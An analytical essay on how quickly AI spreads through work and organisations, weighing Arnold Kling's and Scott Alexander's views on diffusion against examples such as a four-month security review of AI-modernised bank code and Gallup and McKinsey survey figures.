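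Even ordinary chatbots have confused their users. Mollick (2025), in *Mass Intelligence*, describes how ChatGPT users had to pick a model from a menu. Few knew that o3 was far more capable than 4o, whose name has the higher number, and fewer than 7% of paying customers regularly chose o3. Kling dislikes menus, and this is a good example of the harm they do.

With GPT-5, in August 2025, OpenAI began choosing the model for the user, which created a different problem. Willison (2025) quoted Mollick's complaint that people who asked "GPT-5" a question sometimes got one of the best models available and sometimes one of the worst, even within one conversation. GPT-5 came top of the Artificial Analysis ranking at its high setting but below the older GPT-4.1 at its minimal setting. Two people could therefore give opposite reports of the same product and both be right. This makes it harder to check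 whether newer models have dealt with a complaint that refers only to LLMs or agents in general, as Kling's did in March.

### Kling and Scott Alexander on diffusion

In the June 2026 issue, Kling quotes Scott Alexander on diffusion, the spread of a technology from its first users to most people and organisations. Alexander grants that diffusion is very hard but thinks economists exaggerate how slow it must be. Personal computers took only about 20 years to go from being invaluable for most jobs to being used in most of them. Alexander says that early AI has so far spread faster than the PC "in nearly every way".

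There is a plausible reason for that. Karpathy notes in *Power to the people* that electricity, computers and GPS spread from governments or armies to corporations and then to individuals, because new technology is usually scarce, expensive and hard to use. LLMs have instead disproportionately benefited ordinary people from early on. Someone who already had a computer and a browser could try ChatGPT in a minute, without having to buy new equipment as an office that wanted PCs did in 1985.

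Kling replies that diffusion "feels different" this time. He doesn't think LLMs have a killer app, meaning a use so valuable that people will adopt a technology just to get it. The PC had word processing and spreadsheets. A bookkeeper who saw a spreadsheet recalculate a whole budget after one change immediately understood what a PC was for.

A general tool may not need a killer app, though. In *Looking for AI use-cases* (2024), Evans pointed out that a PC can do word processing and graphic design, but only after someone has written a program for each. The hope for LLMs is that one model can do any of these jobs, from analysing a month's customer cancellations to disputing a parking ticket, without anyone writing software for it. If that works, people will adopt LLMs for many small uses, but each user will have to think of them, while the bookkeeper only had to watch a demonstration. So Kling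 may have found a cause of delay even if he is wrong to expect one dominant use.

Coding is the best candidate for a killer app, and Kling nearly says so when he gives software engineers as an example of power users. He does not see power users' skills "diffusing any time soon". This seems slightly at odds with what he wrote in March. Anthropic had listed 24 behaviours that make for safe and effective work with AI, such as clarifying the goal, providing examples and refining the result over several tries. Kling agreed that these were good practices and suggested teaching them in a short course at high school or college. If a short course is enough, the skills could spread within a few years. He could reconcile the two views by saying that the course would cover only the basics, and that what Mollick does takes much longer to learn.

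A technology can also spread even if its first users' skills do not. Most PC users never learned the typed commands that early owners needed, because software companies made them unnecessary. OpenAI tried something similar when it stopped relying on customers to know about o3. So even if Kling's prediction about power users is correct, we can't infer much from it about how many people will use AI or how much it will help them.

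Alexander's second argument, which Kling used against menus, is that capable AI will install itself. Adopting computers was hard because a company had to hire an IT department, cybersecurity experts and so on, whereas artificial general intelligence could start work the day after the company signed a contract. Kling doubts that such AI is near, but he makes a concession here by introducing the passage with "On the other hand" and offering no rebuttal. He even wonders whether the only reason AI has not taken over his own newsletter is that nobody has asked it to.

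Elsewhere he is less generous to people who expect a sudden upheaval. In March he endorsed the columnist Megan McArdle's suggestion that fears of an AI-driven economic collapse are partly projection, because influential people now facing disruption mistake their own troubles for everyone's. Kling says he sees this often. Such projection is a reason to discount the alarm in opinion columns, but it doesn't show that the forecast is wrong, since a writer who is losing work to AI may be biased and also be among the first to notice what it can do.

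### Four months for permission

The strongest answer to Alexander's second argument is an example from Phil Le-Brun and Jana Werner, whom Kling quotes at the end of the June issue. They watched a team at a financial services firm use advanced tools to modernise 100,000 lines of old code in a weekend, saving three months of manual effort. The firm's security review board then insisted on checking the new code by hand, line by line, and scheduled four months to do so.

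Suppose the programming would have taken three months without AI, followed by the same four-month review. The project would have lasted seven months, compared with a little over four with AI. Even if the AI had finished the code in one second, the review would still have taken four months, so no coding model could have made the project twice as fast.

The board may have had good reasons. The firm handles other people's money, and nobody could have read 100,000 lines carefully in a weekend. Kling's argument about cybersecurity applies here, because a quicker release also gives criminals a better chance of finding a flaw that nobody has checked for. He doesn't make the connection, and treats the story only as proof that diffusion is hard.

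The board required a manual audit. Alexander could reply that AI will do the review as well, but somebody would first have to persuade the board that an AI's audit is as good. The firm could run both kinds of audit on several projects and compare the flaws each found. That would take months, and a more capable model would not speed up the manual audits.

Kling titled a July 2025 post "When AI collides with corporate IT", and other writers have described what such collisions involve. Will Larson, quoted in Willison (2026), says a company needs people who understand the problem, people who have used AI tools on that kind of problem, and people who can deal with "old-fashioned IT issues". In a young company one or two people may cover all of this, but a large company needs three separate organisations to work together. Evans writes in *AI, tools and transformation* that a typical big American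 company has hundreds or perhaps thousands of pieces of software and often doesn't know exactly what it has or uses. An AI that installs itself would have to find this software before it could connect to it.

A reader of Mollick's newsletter One Useful Thing says Kling has suggested that every sizable organisation will need an AI "keeper-upper" to separate what is useful from what is a mirage. This seems sensible, but the keeper-upper would need some authority over the review board to be much help in a case like Le-Brun and Werner's.

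Employees may start using AI tools without waiting for the IT department's approval. Albergotti (2026), in *Companies have already lost control of workplace AI*, argues that companies are wasting billions of dollars on AI tools for office workers when an inspired intern can vibe-code something nearly as good over a weekend. He compares this to about 15 years ago, when people began using their own iPhones at work in place of clunky company systems. This kind of adoption would hardly work for code that runs a bank, though.

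### What the surveys can settle

*How AI Is Changing the Way Employees Spend Time at Work* (Gallup, 2026) found that 53% of US employees used AI at work at least a few times a year in the third quarter, and 16% used it daily. ChatGPT was not quite four years old at the time. If occasional use counts, AI has reached most employees much faster than the 20 years Alexander gives for the PC.

But a person who turned on a PC three times a year would hardly have counted as using one for work. Daily use is a fairer standard, and about one employee in six uses AI daily. Alexander also counts his 20 years from when PCs had become invaluable for most jobs, and it is debatable whether AI has got that far. The Gallup figures support Alexander on how quickly people have tried AI, and Kling's feeling that few of them yet depend on it. They can't be used to test Kling's claim about power users, because an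 employee who asks a chatbot for one recipe-like answer a day counts the same as an engineer running a team of agents.

McKinsey (2026), in *The state of AI in 2026*, found that the share of companies reporting any effect of AI on operating profit was flat at 37%. This would make sense if many firms were like the one Le-Brun and Werner watched, with savings in one department and a queue in the next. However, the figure can't show whether the models, the products or the organisations are to blame. It also counts companies with tiny and huge effects the same, so the effects could have grown a great deal while the share stayed flat.

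Profit is an odd measure of diffusion in any case, because it can stay flat while AI spreads quickly. If every firm in an industry uses AI to cut its costs, competition may force them all to cut prices, and customers will get most of the benefit. Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist at Princeton whom Kling featured on "gradual diffusion" in a links post, has made a related point. A reader there picked out his remark that work AI can do is "infinitely reproducible", so its price falls toward its low cost.

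Narayanan, like Kling, expects no sudden break. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, he and Sayash Kapoor argue for treating AI as a transformative but normal technology, like electricity or the internet. In *What will be left for us to work on?* (2026), Narayanan takes seriously the possibility of AI that improves itself, but argues that no laboratory milestone will suddenly put everyone out of work.

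Neither survey can settle that question or test Alexander's claim about AI that installs itself, because both describe how people and companies use current AI. A better test would be to measure how long companies take to start using an AI system in their ordinary work after buying it, and whether that time shrinks as the models improve. Researchers would have to time the approvals separately from the technical work, because even if an AI finished the installation overnight, the company could still take four months to approve it.
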